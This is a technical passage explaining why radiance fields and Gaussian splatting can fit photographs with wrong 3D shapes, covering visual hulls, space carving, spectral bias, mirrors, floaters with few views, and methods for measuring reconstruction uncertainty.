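The new views failed because the network has to fill in colours for rays that lie between the photographed ones. This is easy on the true surface, since a matt spot keeps its colour when the camera moves. But on the sphere, a single spot may have to change from red to grey within a few degrees. According to Zhang and colleagues, the network can fill in the gaps correctly even on the wrong shape if the training views are extremely dense, because the gaps are then small enough.

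### If every outside ray were photographed

The extreme case of that exception involves the scene's *light field*, which is the colour of the light along every ray. If cameras recorded every ray that leaves the scene, a program could paint the recorded colours onto a sphere around it, with the colour at each point depending on the viewing direction. The sphere would reproduce every view from outside, including any that an experimenter held back, so even all the outside views together leave the shape completely undetermined. Rasmuson and colleagues note that perfect modelling of view-dependent colour would allow a sphere to stand in for every scene.

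In the bulldozer experiment, held-out views showed that the sphere was wrong, but in this limit the sphere would reproduce them perfectly. Only views from inside the sphere could contradict it. For example, two cameras inside the sphere could point in the same direction along the same line, one in front of the bulldozer and the other behind it. The first should see the bulldozer and the second whatever lies beyond it, but both rays end at the same point on the sphere, which can have only one colour in that direction.

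No real set of photographs comes near this limit, but milder versions of the problem occur in practice. *VDN-NeRF* (2023) concludes that the ambiguity persists whenever the part of the model that handles view-dependent colour has enough capacity. Reducing the capacity helps, but the best amount differs between scenes, and finding it takes repeated training and a reference shape, which would make the reconstruction largely unnecessary. When Rasmuson and colleagues turned a trained NeRF into a mesh, they found the worst errors on surfaces whose colour changes strongly with viewing direction. *Reducing Shape-Radiance Ambiguity in Radiance Fields with a Closed-Form Color Estimation Method* (Fang, Song and colleagues, 2023) limits the model's freedom by calculating colours directly from the density and the photographs, so that training cannot adjust them independently to compensate for a wrong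 shape.

Orsingher and colleagues measured how much image quality and shape accuracy can diverge on a real scene, a truck for which they had 250 photographs and a laser scan. They trained on 90% of the photographs and tested on the rest. They measured shape error with the Chamfer distance, which is the average squared distance from each laser point to the nearest model point, plus the average squared distance from each model point to the nearest laser point.

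| Version | Score on held-out photographs (dB, higher is better) | Chamfer distance (× 10⁻³, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain NeRF | 21.24 | 2.38 |
| With added depths | 20.89 | 1.97 |
| With added depths and surface orientations | 21.00 | 1.89 |

The version that best reproduced the held-out photographs had the worst shape. Adding depths and orientations improved the shape score by about 21%. These came from a conventional reconstruction program that used the same training photographs, so the improvement required no new pictures. However, this is only one scene, and the image scores differ by at most a third of a decibel. Some of the error may also come from featureless surfaces, where a wrong shape can reproduce the photographs without view-dependent colour.

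### Silhouettes and the visual hull

If the program knows which pixels show only background, a photograph limits the object's shape, whatever the object's colours. The object's outline and the camera's position define a cone that must contain the object. With several cameras, the object must lie where all the cones overlap. Laurentini (1994), in *The visual hull concept for silhouette-based image understanding*, studied which parts of an object such outlines can reveal. The *visual hull* is the largest shape that has the same silhouettes as the object from a given set of viewpoints.

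For a bowl, the visual hull is a solid lump, filled level to the rim. Every line of sight through the hollow also hits the bowl, so the hollow never shows in a silhouette. Bottino and Laurentini (2006), in *Retrieval of shape from silhouettes*, give a similar example in which a small cube sits inside a cavity without changing any of the outlines. They also prove that moving the cameras closer doesn't change the visual hull, as long as the viewpoints surround the object and stay outside its convex hull, the shape of a wrapping stretched tightly around it. To reveal the bowl's hollow in a silhouette, a camera would have to go inside it, below the rim.

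If colours may vary freely with direction, only silhouettes give information about shape. *A Theory of Shape by Space Carving* (Kutulakos and Seitz, 2000) shows that some choice of colours always makes the visual hull match the photographs. A flat lid on the bowl could show each camera the correct view of the inside, including the cube. The bulldozer's sphere worked the same way but was even less constrained, because the background was painted on it too.

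### One colour per point

Without view-dependent colour, each point on a surface must look the same to every camera that sees it. The sphere then cannot reproduce the photographs, because no single colour matches the spot that three cameras recorded as red, yellow and grey.

Kutulakos and Seitz call a shape *photo-consistent* if its visible points can have colours, within the permitted rule, that reproduce all the photographs. The shape must also cover every pixel that shows the object and none that shows the background. Several shapes may pass this test. The *photo hull* is the union of all of them within some starting volume, and a program can find it by carving:

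1. Start with a block of small cubes that contains the whole scene.
2. Pick a cube on the surface and look up its colour in every photograph whose camera has a clear view of it.
3. If the colours disagree, remove the cube. Repeat until every cube on the surface passes.

This removes the bowl's lid if the inside of the bowl has a pattern. Suppose the white bottom has a blue dot. One camera records blue through a given cube of the lid and another records white, so the program removes the cube and continues downwards.

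Carving never removes too much, because taking material away can only make a remaining point visible to more cameras. If the cameras that now see a point record inconsistent colours there, adding more cameras cannot make the colours consistent. So no photo-consistent shape inside the current block contains that point, and removing it is safe. The order of removal does not affect the result.

The photo hull therefore contains the true scene if the surfaces obey the colour rule and the photographs are free of noise, but it may be much larger. For example, two cameras might be 3 m in front of a blank white wall 4 m wide, 2 m apart and placed symmetrically about its centre. In the horizontal slice at camera height, the photo hull is a white triangle that has the wall as its base and sticks out 2 m in the middle. Every line of sight that hits this bulge would otherwise have hit the white wall,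 so both photographs stay the same. The flat wall and any smaller white bulge inside the triangle match the photographs equally well.

Kutulakos and Seitz saw this happen with a computer-generated building and 24 cameras placed inside and outside it. The reconstruction looked very good from viewpoints near the original cameras, but a view from above showed bulging walls. Their method returns the largest shape consistent with the photographs, so it makes a blank wall as thick as they allow. A method that prefers smooth surfaces might have returned flat walls, but Kutulakos and Seitz object that such methods also tend to penalise the sharp edges of real objects. Adding the single view from above to the input greatly improved the result.

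*When is the Shape of a Scene Unique Given its Light-Field* (Baker, Sim and Kanade, 2003) shows that the complete light field of a matt scene, which is equivalent to unlimited photographs, determines the scene's shape unless some extended region sends out light of constant brightness and colour. If the inside of a white bowl glowed evenly, it would look the same as a flat white lid in every picture taken from outside the rim. For matt scenes, the rule of one colour per point therefore reduces the ambiguity from almost any shape to the shape of uniform regions.

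The condition concerns the light that reaches the camera, so uniform paint alone does not meet it. A white wall with a lamp near one end gets darker towards the other, and in principle a program can use that gradient to help work out the wall's shape. In practice, a program must tolerate small colour errors. Kutulakos and Seitz allowed 6% in their experiments with real objects, and many gradients on a white wall are fainter than that over the distances that matter.

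A matt colour rule also needs some knowledge of where space is empty. Without it, a trivial solution can reproduce any finite set of photographs. In this solution, all of space is solid except for a small bubble around each camera, and the inside of each bubble is painted with that camera's photograph. Each painted point is visible to only one camera, so no two photographs can show it in different colours. Kutulakos and Seitz rule this out by carving only within a chosen starting volume.

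Real surfaces often break the rule, and then carving removes material that should have stayed. Kutulakos and Seitz photographed a stone gargoyle from 16 sides by turning it under fixed lights. Shadows moved across the stone as it turned, so the same spot had different colours in different photographs, and the program cut holes in the surface. A shiny car would cause similar trouble even under constant light, because its highlights move with the camera. NeRF avoids this by letting the colour of each point vary with viewing direction. To match the photographs, a wrong shape would need colours that change abruptly with direction, and NeRF relies on its network to make such changes harder to learn.

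## Why does training usually find a roughly correct shape?

Nothing in the photometric loss rules out the painted sphere, yet a trained NeRF usually contains something close to the real object. Zhang and colleagues, who constructed the sphere, also proposed the usual explanation, which has two premises and a conclusion:

1. On a wrong shape, colours must change rapidly with viewing direction to match the photographs. On the right shape, they change slowly or not at all.
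2. NeRF's network represents slow changes with direction more easily than rapid ones.
3. Training therefore favours the right shape.

They offered this as a hypothesis. Later work supports the first premise for matt, patterned surfaces, but it is false for mirrors.

### How a depth error becomes a change of colour

Wang and Miller (2026), in *When 3D Gaussian Splatting Recovers Real Surfaces*, worked out how rapid the changes must be. Suppose the real surface is a flat patterned wall, and the model has an opaque sheet at a distance Δz in front of it. Take a point on the sheet at sideways position x₀. A camera that sees this point at an angle α from straight on should record the part of the wall where its ray would have landed:

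x = x₀ + Δz tan α

As the camera moves, the ray sweeps across the wall, so the point on the sheet must show one part of the pattern after another. If the pattern contains a wave sin(kx), then for moderate angles, where tan α ≈ α, the point must show

sin(kx₀ + kΔz · α)

Its colour therefore oscillates with the viewing angle at a frequency of about kΔz. A finer pattern or a larger depth error makes it oscillate faster. On the wall, Δz is zero, so a matt point keeps the same colour from every angle, however fine the pattern is.

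Wang and Miller give the example of a brick wall with lines 5 mm apart, so k = 2π/0.005 ≈ 1,257 per metre. A sheet 5 cm in front of the wall needs a frequency of 1,257 × 0.05 ≈ 63, or one full cycle of colour about every 6° of camera movement.

Gaussian splatting puts a definite limit on such changes. Each blob's colour is a sum of *spherical harmonics*, which play the same role on a sphere as sine waves do in a Fourier series. If the sum stops at degree L, the colour cannot contain a frequency above L along any circle of directions. Typical programs use a degree of 2 or 3. At L = 3, the depth error for the lines on the brick wall can be at most about 3/1,257 m, or 2.4 mm. The limit is 48 cm for a pattern that repeats every metre, and there is no limit for a blank wall.

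Wang and Miller's theorem compares the lowest loss that each surface can reach. On the true surface, only the gloss varies with direction. If it varies smoothly, the loss falls at least as fast as (1 + L(L+1))⁻ˢ, up to a constant, where s is larger for smoother gloss. On the false sheet, the loss stays above a fixed amount as long as L is below about kΔz, because a sum of slower waves cannot reproduce any part of a faster wave over a full circle. If some L is high enough to fit the gloss but too low to fit the false pattern, the true surface fits better at that L. At a much higher L, the false sheet can fit perfectly too.

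Real cameras cover only part of the circle, and on that part slow waves can partly reproduce a fast one, so kΔz gives only a rough threshold. The theorem also doesn't establish which surface training will reach, only which one could achieve the lower loss.

Wang and Miller fitted Gaussian splatting to 100 computer-generated shapes, changing only L. For about 89% of the shapes, the shape error generally grew with L, while the average image score rose slightly. The error often jumped between L = 6 and L = 12. At L = 24, one model of a glinting object had most of its blobs in an opaque layer away from the real surface, but it still rendered good images.

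They found no such collapse in ten collections of real scenes, even at L = 24. Between L = 3 and L = 24, the average shape error rose from 0.0220 to 0.0254 (as a fraction of the scene's diagonal) and the average image score rose from 29.6 to 30.2 dB. As the theory predicts, the shapes got worse and the pictures got better in all ten collections, but only slightly.

Wang and Miller suggest that rich texture keeps models of real scenes from collapsing, but this is probably not the whole explanation. One of the ten collections, T-LESS, consists of objects with hardly any texture, and its models did not collapse either. Another, DTU, has only 49 or 64 photographs of each scene, whereas a blob with L = 24 has 625 adjustable numbers for each colour channel, so a small enough blob in the wrong place could match every photograph. Something else must help keep the blobs near the surface. It may be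 the starting point, since programs usually place the first blobs at the structure-from-motion points, most of which already lie on real surfaces.

### Why the network prefers slow changes

NeRF has no fixed limit like L. Its network can represent the sphere, so if training doesn't produce the sphere, it must be because training favors other shapes.

Deep networks tend to learn slowly varying functions, a tendency called *spectral bias*. This bias alone would not favour the right shape, because the colours of a patterned wall change rapidly with position. NeRF's design weakens the bias for position and largely keeps it for direction.

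It does this with *positional encoding*, which replaces each coordinate p with a list of waves: sin p, cos p, sin 2p, cos 2p, sin 4p and so on, doubling the frequency each time. Two points 0.001 apart have almost identical coordinates, but sin(512p) can differ by about 0.5 between them. The network then needs only a modest weight on that wave to give the two points different colours. The list for position has six more doublings than the list for direction, so its highest frequency is 64 times as high. Direction also enters near the end of the network, where few layers remain to build a complicated function of it.

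Zhang and colleagues tested this design by replacing the colour part of NeRF with a plain network that received position and direction together at its first layer, both encoded with the longer list of waves. They left the density part unchanged. They trained both versions from scratch on three DTU objects and scored them on held-out views, some between the training cameras and some beyond them.

| DTU object | NeRF, between cameras (dB) | Plain network, between cameras (dB) | NeRF, beyond cameras (dB) | Plain network, beyond cameras (dB) |
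|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scan 65 | 33.47 | 28.55 | 28.41 | 21.65 |
| Scan 106 | 35.12 | 30.29 | 30.65 | 26.38 |
| Scan 118 | 37.53 | 35.31 | 31.82 | 29.58 |

If colours run from 0 to 1, the score in decibels is −10 log₁₀ of the average squared error. A score 10 decibels higher means a tenth of the squared error, and 3 decibels higher means about half. For scan 65, the plain network roughly tripled the squared error in views from between the cameras, raising the typical error from about 2% to 4% of the full brightness range. In views from beyond the cameras, the squared error grew almost fivefold, and the typical error rose from about 4% to 8%.

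These results show that the design matters for new views, but they measure pictures, not shapes. A network with the right shape could score just as badly if its unrestricted colours were wrong in views between the cameras. The experiment also changed both the layer where direction enters and the number of waves used to encode it, so it doesn't show which matters more.

*VDN-NeRF* varied the number of network layers that handle directional colour and compared each reconstructed shape with the true one. For a boat whose colours changed little with direction, the shape was most accurate with one layer and got worse with more, as the simplicity argument predicts. For a metallic ball, the shape kept improving up to eight layers. With too few layers, the network cannot reproduce reflections as colour, and training may distort the shape to reproduce them instead. A stronger preference for colours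 that change slowly with direction therefore does not always produce a more accurate shape.

### Adding explicit penalties

Since the best number of layers depends on the object, *VDN-NeRF* keeps the number fixed and trains the model to render features that depend little on lighting, as well as colours. A second network, trained to predict depth from pictures, converts each photograph into a map of these features. The model must use the same shape to render both the features and the colours.

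The test used eight computer-generated scenes in which the lamp moved with the camera. The score was the volume shared by the model and the true object, divided by the total volume covered by either. It rose from 0.639 to 0.708. In a separate comparison with a stationary lamp, it rose less, from 0.631 to 0.668. The depth network had already trained on other scenes, so some of the improvement may come from that earlier training.

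Fang and colleagues target rapid colour changes more directly. For each point, their program collects the colours from all the photographs, giving most weight to cameras with a clear view of the point, and fits spherical harmonics of degree 2 to them. It then renders the photographs with the fitted colours. If the point is in the wrong place, the collected colours usually change too fast with viewing direction for degree 2 to fit them, and the rendering is poor. They added this rendering error to the training loss of DVGO, a radiance field stored in a grid, and tested the result on computer-generated scenes with known depths. The accuracy of the depth maps rose from 25.46 to 26.36 dB, which is about 19% less squared error.

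Another common penalty, the *distortion loss*, discourages density scattered along a ray. In the same test, it raised the depth score only to 25.68 dB, while the two penalties together reached 26.68 dB. The distortion loss removes haze and floating specks, but it does not penalise an opaque sheet in the wrong place, because the sheet's density is already in one spot. It also made no difference in a scene with a microphone, where DVGO treated part of the cable as black background despite having 100 photographs. The calculated colours corrected that error.

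Yang, Liu and Han (2026) use spectral bias deliberately in *3D Gaussian Splatting within Self-Learned Neural View-Dependent Color Fields*. In ordinary Gaussian splatting, each blob stores its colour independently. Their method uses one network to calculate the colours of all the foreground blobs and penalises rapid changes in the network's output. On 15 DTU objects, the average shape error (Chamfer distance) fell by 41%, from 1.92 to 1.13, while the image score rose only from 32.56 to 32.77 dB.

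The improvement was much smaller for methods that already constrain the shape. For 2DGS, which replaces the blobs with flat discs, the average fell from 0.80 to 0.77, and the results got worse for six of the 15 objects. For PGSR, which also penalises disagreement between views, the average fell from 0.53 to 0.51. Yang and colleagues also trained the colour network to match the photographs at the estimated surface and to return black just in front of and behind it, so spectral bias may not account for the whole gain.

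Directional colour can also help identify unreliable blobs. *Revisiting Photometric Ambiguity for Accurate Gaussian-Splatting Surface Reconstruction* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sums the squares of each blob's direction-dependent coefficients. A very high total suggests that the photographs of the blob are inconsistent, and a very low one often means that few photographs constrain it. The method flags the top and bottom 5% in most scenes, then corrects the flagged blobs using surface orientations derived from a learned depth network.

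On six large real scenes, the complete system raised the F1 score, which combines accuracy and completeness of the surface, from 0.522 to 0.589. The largest single step, from 0.522 to 0.547, came from adding the learned depths, so much of the improvement depends on knowledge from other scenes. Adding the correction only where flagged raised the score of an otherwise complete version from 0.566 to 0.576, whereas applying it everywhere lowered the score to 0.557.

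The shape can be right even when the total is high. According to *Compact Neural Appearance Models for Efficient Gaussian Splatting* (2026), directional colour in real captures can also absorb shadows, changes in exposure and movement in the scene. In one garden scene, the directional colour reveals a patch of grass that the camera operator stepped on between photographs. Even a correct model of the ground would need colours that differ between cameras, contrary to the first premise.

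### A mirror reverses the argument

A flat mirror is a worse case for the simplicity argument. Suppose one hangs on a wall, with a bookcase 2 m in front of it. Light from a book's spine bounces off the glass and reaches the camera along the same line as light from a point 2 m behind the glass would. This is true for every camera position in front of the mirror, so a window onto a second, reversed room would give the same pictures of the bookcase.

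In the second room, the spines are matt surfaces whose colours don't change with direction. But if the model puts an opaque surface where the mirror is, each point on it must show one spine after another as the camera moves. The formula for the false sheet also applies to this surface, with Δz = 2 m. If the pattern of spines repeats every 5 cm, then k ≈ 126 per metre and the surface's colours must vary with direction at a frequency of about 250. The false room needs no directional change, so the simplicity argument implies that training will select the false room.

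The usual remedies don't correct the false room behind a mirror. More photographs from the front also fit the false room, and a tighter limit on how much colour can vary with viewing direction makes the real mirror even harder to represent. Point matching doesn't help either, because it can match a reflected book between photographs like a real one and place it behind the wall.

*Mirror-3DGS* (2024) reports that ordinary Gaussian splatting tends to generate points behind mirrors. *MirrorGaussian* (2024) adds that reflections often look blurry or have specks floating behind the glass, because views from the front and back of the mirror are inconsistent. For example, if the photographer also takes pictures in the bedroom next door, a false bookcase behind the mirror would have to stand in the middle of the real bedroom. The photographer's reflection is another clue that the room behind the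 mirror is false, because it moves from picture to picture while everything else in that room stays still.

Which explanation of the pictures is simpler depends on what the model can express. If a model can represent reflection, a single room with a mirror is simpler than two rooms. But a standard radiance field stores the colour of each point and cannot calculate it from the rest of the scene, so to fit the pictures it needs either a second room or a surface with extremely complicated colours.

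The remedies therefore add reflection to the model. *Mirror-3DGS* gives each blob an extra number between 0 and 1, the probability that it belongs to a mirror, and then renders each picture in two parts:

1. It renders the room from the real camera position and keeps everything outside the mirror.
2. It reflects the camera to the other side of the mirror, renders the same room from there, and keeps only the part inside the mirror. A camera 2 m in front of the glass becomes one 2 m behind it.

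The model now contains only one bookcase and can show its reflection without rapid colour changes. Earlier methods such as Mirror-NeRF trace reflected rays through the scene, a slow step that *Mirror-3DGS* avoids. *MirrorGaussian* uses the same symmetry between the room and its reflection, and it lets a user insert a new object or another mirror into the scene. If the model had built a false room behind the glass instead, a vase added in front of the glass would have no reflection.

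### Gloss and glass

Glossy objects raise a similar problem, but their reflections are usually blurred or distorted. A lamp's reflection can turn a point on a polished table from brown to white when the camera moves only a few degrees. Li and colleagues found that splatting can imitate such effects with extra blobs that hide one another differently from each viewpoint. On DTU, two earlier splatting methods, including PGSR, got the shape of some shiny regions wrong. Li and colleagues used learned depths to recover these regions better, and their average error over all the objects was 0.46, compared with 0.52 for PGSR.

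An explicit model of reflection helps only when its assumptions match the scene. Ref-NeRF, a variant of NeRF, calculates colour from the direction a viewing ray would bounce off the surface. For a distant lamp, every point on the table can then share one simple rule: it is bright if the ray bounces towards the lamp. This makes the true surface easy to represent again, if the lamp stays still. In *VDN-NeRF*'s scenes with a moving lamp, Ref-NeRF scored 0.442 for overlap with the true shape, the lowest of the 13 methods tested, while plain NeRF scored 0.481.

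Transparent objects cause a different error, because a standard radiance field models light as travelling in straight lines. A coin under 8 cm of water appears to be about 6 cm down when seen from almost directly above, because light bends at the surface. A straight-ray model can fit photographs from above by putting the coin at 6 cm, with no directional colour. The coin appears even shallower from a slant, so no single position fits every view.

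Penalties can also favour the wrong shape here. The distortion loss discourages material at two separate places along a ray, but a tinted window with a wall behind it really does have material at both. Wang and Miller exclude mirrors and transparency from their theorem because the colours on the true surface may then change as fast as those on a false one.

In all these scenes, training tends towards whatever shape makes the colours easiest for the model to represent. For an opaque, matt object with a detailed pattern, that shape is usually close to the real one, but for a mirror it can be a room that doesn't exist.

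## How much do repeated trainings on few photographs disagree?

The preference for simple colours helps less with only three photographs, because many shapes can have simple colours and still match every pixel. Training the same program on the photographs twice and comparing the two scenes is one way to find out how much the photographs leave undetermined. Gaussian splatting suits this experiment because its training includes random steps and can fit a small scene in a few minutes.

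### How Gaussian splatting builds a scene

Kerbl, Kopanas and colleagues (2023), in *3D Gaussian Splatting for Real-Time Radiance Field Rendering*, used between one and five million blobs for each real scene. A blob stores 59 numbers: three for its centre μ, three for its lengths along its own axes, four for its orientation, one for its opacity α, and 48 for its colour (16 spherical-harmonic coefficients each for red, green and blue). The lengths and the orientation together give a 3×3 matrix Σ, and the blob's opacity at a point x is

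α exp(−½ (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

This equals α at the centre and fades smoothly outwards. To render a picture, the program flattens each blob into an ellipse on the image, sorts the ellipses by depth and blends them from front to back.

Training goes as follows:

1. Start. The program puts a round blob at each point that structure from motion has found, with a size equal to the average distance to the three nearest points.
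2. Adjust. It fits the blobs' numbers by the same loop as NeRF, one photograph at a time.
3. Add and remove. Every 100 rounds, it looks for blobs that the adjustments keep pulling strongly across the image, a sign that their surroundings fit badly. It copies the small ones and moves each copy in the direction of the pull. It replaces each large one with two blobs 1.6 times smaller, at random positions drawn from the old blob's own bell curve. It also deletes blobs that have become almost transparent.

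The starting points matter a great deal. On three real scenes, starting from random points lowered the average score on held-out views from 26.05 to 20.42 dB. But random points worked well for computer-generated objects, where the camera poses were exact and the images covered every side.

The random positions in step 3 depend on the *seed*, the number that starts the random number generator. Two runs with the same seed can still differ, because a graphics processor adds many small corrections in no fixed order and rounds after each addition. When rounding to three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 + 4 gives 1,000 from left to right, but 1,010 if the two fours are added first. *SprintGS* (2026) mentions this effect and reports that image quality varied little over five runs on 13 standard scenes. Those scenes come with many photographs, which keep most of these small differences from growing.

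### Why few photographs leave floaters

A *floater* is a patch of density that a scene model places in space that is really empty. Suppose two cameras with 50 mm lenses and sensors 36 mm wide stand 1 m apart, both pointing straight at a brick wall 4 m away. A red brick directly ahead of the left camera appears 50 × 1/4 = 12.5 mm off-centre in the right camera's picture, inside the frame. A red blob 0.5 m in front of the left camera, with one eighth of the brick's width and height, would cover the same pixels as the brick in the left picture. In the right picture it would be 100 mm off-centre, far outside the frame, so a scene containing the blob still matches both photographs.

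The blob also hides the brick from the left camera. Only the right camera constrains that part of the wall, so the wall's depth there can be wrong too. A third camera 10 cm from the left one would reveal the blob, because the blob would appear 10 mm off-centre, in front of a different part of the wall.

To remove floaters near the cameras, Kerbl and colleagues' program lowers every blob's opacity almost to zero every 3,000 rounds, and training then restores it where needed to match the photographs. This doesn't help with the red blob in front of the left camera. If the blob hides the brick, training to match the left photograph tends to make the blob opaque again.

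Fewer photographs also mean fewer matched points, and so fewer starting blobs. Shivakumara, Eilertsen and Lundin Palmerius (2026), in *Beyond Monoscopic Viewing*, point out that the program makes new blobs only from existing ones, so a region that had none at the start is hard to fill. Keeping everything else the same, they trained on every fourth, eighth or sixteenth photograph of eight scenes, once with the usual starting points and once with extra points from a network that predicts 3D positions from pictures.

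In one room scene, adding the extra points removed a floater but barely changed the image scores. On a flat display, only 41% of 20 viewers preferred the version without the floater. In a virtual-reality headset, which shows each eye its own view, all 20 viewers in a second group preferred it. A floater may change few pixels in any one picture and still be obvious to someone who can see its depth.

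### Two fields from the same photographs

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *CoR-GS*, trained two Gaussian fields at the same time on the same few photographs and measured how much the fields came to differ. They compared positions by counting how many blobs in one field had a counterpart nearby in the other, and by measuring the average distance between counterparts. They also compared the two fields' rendered colours and depth maps from viewpoints without a training photograph.

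The two fields diverged in both respects, mostly while the program was adding blobs. Zhang, Li and colleagues attribute this to the random placement of new blobs, which ignores where the surfaces are. Later adjustments can correct a badly placed blob when there are many photographs, but often cannot when there are only three, so the errors accumulate.

They then tested whether disagreement reveals errors. They ranked regions by how much the fields disagreed, removed those with the most disagreement and measured the accuracy of the rest. The more they removed, the more accurate the remainder became. Part of this result follows from arithmetic, because if two fields put the same spot on a wall 20 cm apart, at least one of them is wrong by 10 cm or more. But arithmetic does not guarantee that the regions of agreement are accurate, since both fields could have the same error there.

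The experiment had no laser scans, so its reference for positions and depths was another Gaussian field, trained on many photographs of the same scene. This is reasonable for identifying floaters, because extra views usually expose them. However, errors that Gaussian splatting makes regardless of the number of photographs, such as a false room behind a mirror, would count as correct.

CoR-GS uses the disagreement to improve the fit in two ways. At intervals, it deletes blobs that have no nearby counterpart in the other field. It also renders both fields from made-up camera positions near the real ones and penalises any difference between the pictures. At the end it keeps one of the two fields. LLFF, a collection of eight real scenes photographed from the front, gave these average scores on held-out views:

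| Training photographs | Plain Gaussian splatting (dB) | CoR-GS (dB) | Approximate reduction in squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 19.22 | 20.45 | 25% |
| 6 | 23.80 | 24.49 | 15% |
| 9 | 25.44 | 26.06 | 13% |

The gain is largest with three photographs, which constrain the scene least. Deleting unmatched blobs alone raised the three-view score to 19.62 dB, and penalising differences between renderings alone raised it to 20.26 dB. Training three or four fields together raised it slightly more, to 20.58 and 20.61 dB. CoR-GS also used about a third fewer blobs than plain splatting.

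Requiring two fields to agree adds no information about the scene, because both see the same photographs. It is a prior in favour of shapes that two random trainings can both reach. Learned depths bring in outside knowledge and can still help. A version of splatting with such depths scored 20.43 dB with three photographs, and 20.93 dB when combined with CoR-GS.

Films of moving scenes have a similar shortage of views, because each camera records only one view of each instant. *FreeTimeGS++* (2026) trained a Gaussian model of each moving scene ten times with identical settings. The scores differed noticeably between runs for some scenes, and the paper warns that different runs can explain the same frames in different ways.

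### Disagreement within one field

There are also ways to look for unconstrained parts without training twice. *DriftNeRF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that the photometric loss is computed separately for each ray. The loss measures how well the densities along a ray blend into the right colour, but includes no comparison with the densities at nearby points on other rays.

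Their measure makes this comparison inside a single NeRF. For a sample point i with density σᵢ, they average the densities at nearby points on other rays, giving closer points more weight. If σ̄ᵢ is that average, the disagreement is

D = mean of (σ̄ᵢ − σᵢ)²

When plain NeRF was trained on three photographs of each of eight computer-generated scenes, D levelled off near 0.3, even though the model fitted its training pixels. D was about 0.11 for a version that gradually introduces the fine waves of the positional encoding. When Wang and colleagues added D itself to the training loss, it fell to about 0.02.

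Scores on held-out views improved as D fell, from 15.83 dB for plain NeRF to 20.83 dB for DriftNeRF. Wang and colleagues call this "co-movement, not prediction", because comparing three methods at a single number of photographs cannot establish a relationship.

Another reason for caution is that the edges of real objects raise D, just as floaters do. In a NeRF, density depends only on position, so two rays that cross at a point always get the same density there. D therefore measures how much density changes over short distances. A uniform fog would have a D of zero, and only the photometric loss rules it out. The added penalty slightly lowered the scores on two of the eight scenes compared with FreeNeRF, an earlier method for few photographs. Both scenes contain shiny or thin parts, where nearby points need not belong to the same surface.

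The effect of the penalty depends on the number of photographs, as expected if it supplies information the photographs lack. With three views, DriftNeRF beat FreeNeRF by 0.42 to 0.65 dB on three collections of scenes. With nine views, the two were within 0.06 dB of each other.

### How far can a trained model move?

If many scenes fit the photographs, we should be able to change a trained model without making it fit them worse. *Bayes' Rays* (Goli, Reading and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a two-dimensional scene in which two cameras look at a blue line with a green middle. The green part can bend into many different curves without changing any of the four recorded pixels. The curve a NeRF finds may depend on the random seed.

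Their method measures this freedom in one finished NeRF:

1. Lay a grid over the scene and give each grid point a small displacement, initially zero. Together, the displacements warp the space in which the NeRF sits, as if it were set in rubber.
2. For each displacement θᵢ, calculate how quickly the rendered colours C change when θᵢ moves away from zero.
3. If the colours change quickly, the photographs hold that part of the scene in place. If they hardly change, it can move.

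Training has already minimised the loss, so near zero displacement the loss rises like the bottom of a bowl, and the steepness of the bowl shows how tightly the photographs constrain each part. Treating the displacements as independent, Goli and colleagues estimate the freedom of θᵢ as

uᵢ = 1/√( (2/R) Σᵣ |∂C(r)/∂θᵢ|² + 2λ )

where the sum runs over R sampled rays and λ is a tiny constant that keeps uᵢ finite when nothing affects the colours. The middle of a blank wall can slide sideways without changing a pixel, so uᵢ is large there. At the edge of a window, a small sideways shift changes many pixels, so uᵢ is small. The photographs themselves do not appear in the formula, which needs only the trained model and the camera poses.

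The calculation takes about 90 seconds. The standard alternative is to train an *ensemble*, a set of models that differ only in their seeds, and use their spread to measure uncertainty. Goli and colleagues compared their method with an ensemble of ten NeRFs on eight real scenes, four of them rooms with measured depths. They discarded pixels, starting with those estimated to be most uncertain, and checked how quickly the average depth error of the rest fell. On this test, one perturbed NeRF did almost as well as the ensemble.

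The two measures can still miss different things. Small displacements reach only scenes close to the trained one. A wire cube and its depth-reversed copy may both fit distant photographs, but there may be no series of small shifts that turns one into the other while still fitting them. Two training runs with different seeds might produce one each. The warp also moves each colour along with its density, so it does not cover wrong shapes whose colours have changed to compensate, as on the painted sphere.

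Using an ensemble's disagreement to make decisions has its own difficulties. In *AugSplat*, Lazzaroni, Bollati and colleagues (2026) trained five NeRFs on 26 photographs of a scene, rendered 200 extra views and used these to help train a Gaussian field. They gave less weight to pixels on which the NeRFs disagreed. However, the program scales the disagreement separately within each view, so the most consistent pixels in a view get full weight even if the NeRFs disagree about all of it. Lazzaroni and colleagues call the weighting a "practical heuristic", and the weights are not probabilities that the pixels are right.

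### Drawing several scenes from a learned prior

An ensemble shows which scenes a training procedure happens to reach, but not how probable each one is. To assign probabilities, a program needs an explicit prior. If z is a scene and y the photographs, Bayes' rule gives

p(z | y) ∝ p(z) p(y | z)

The prior p(z) is the probability of the scene before anyone has seen the photographs, and p(y | z) is the probability that the scene would produce them. The result, p(z | y), is the *posterior*.

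Haider and Rosenbaum (2026), in *Predicting 3D structure by latent posterior sampling*, learned p(z) from pictures of thousands of computer-generated cars and, separately, a few hundred chairs. They compressed each object into 1,024 numbers, then trained a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into new examples like those it was trained on. To generate a chair that fits a photograph, they start from noise and take 1,000 steps. Each step moves the numbers towards a typical chair and then shifts them to reduce the photometric loss. Starting from different noise can produce a different chair for the same photograph.

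When one photograph showed a chair from an informative angle, the samples were almost identical. When the angle was less informative, the samples had different legs, armrests and backs, though each sample was consistent when viewed from every side. Given the depths of only 5% of the pixels in one view, the samples matched in shape and differed only in colour.

Averaging the samples raises the image score but blurs the object. Suppose a pixel is equally likely to show a black armrest (0) or a white background (1). Guessing black gives an average squared error of 0.5, because the guess is wrong half the time. Guessing grey (0.5) scores better, with an error of 0.25 every time, although neither possible chair has a half-transparent armrest. A program that returns only the average therefore shows neither of the two possible chairs.

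The spread of the samples also depends on the sampling method, not only on the photographs. Haider and Rosenbaum set by hand how strongly each step follows the photometric loss, and their sampler only approximates the posterior. They tested it on small pictures of single objects and name larger and more varied scenes as the main remaining challenge.

### When every run agrees

If two runs fit the photographs equally well but return different shapes, then the photographs and the program's fixed priors don't fully determine the shape. If one run fits worse, its training may have stopped at a poor solution, and the difference in fit could be used to choose between the two shapes.

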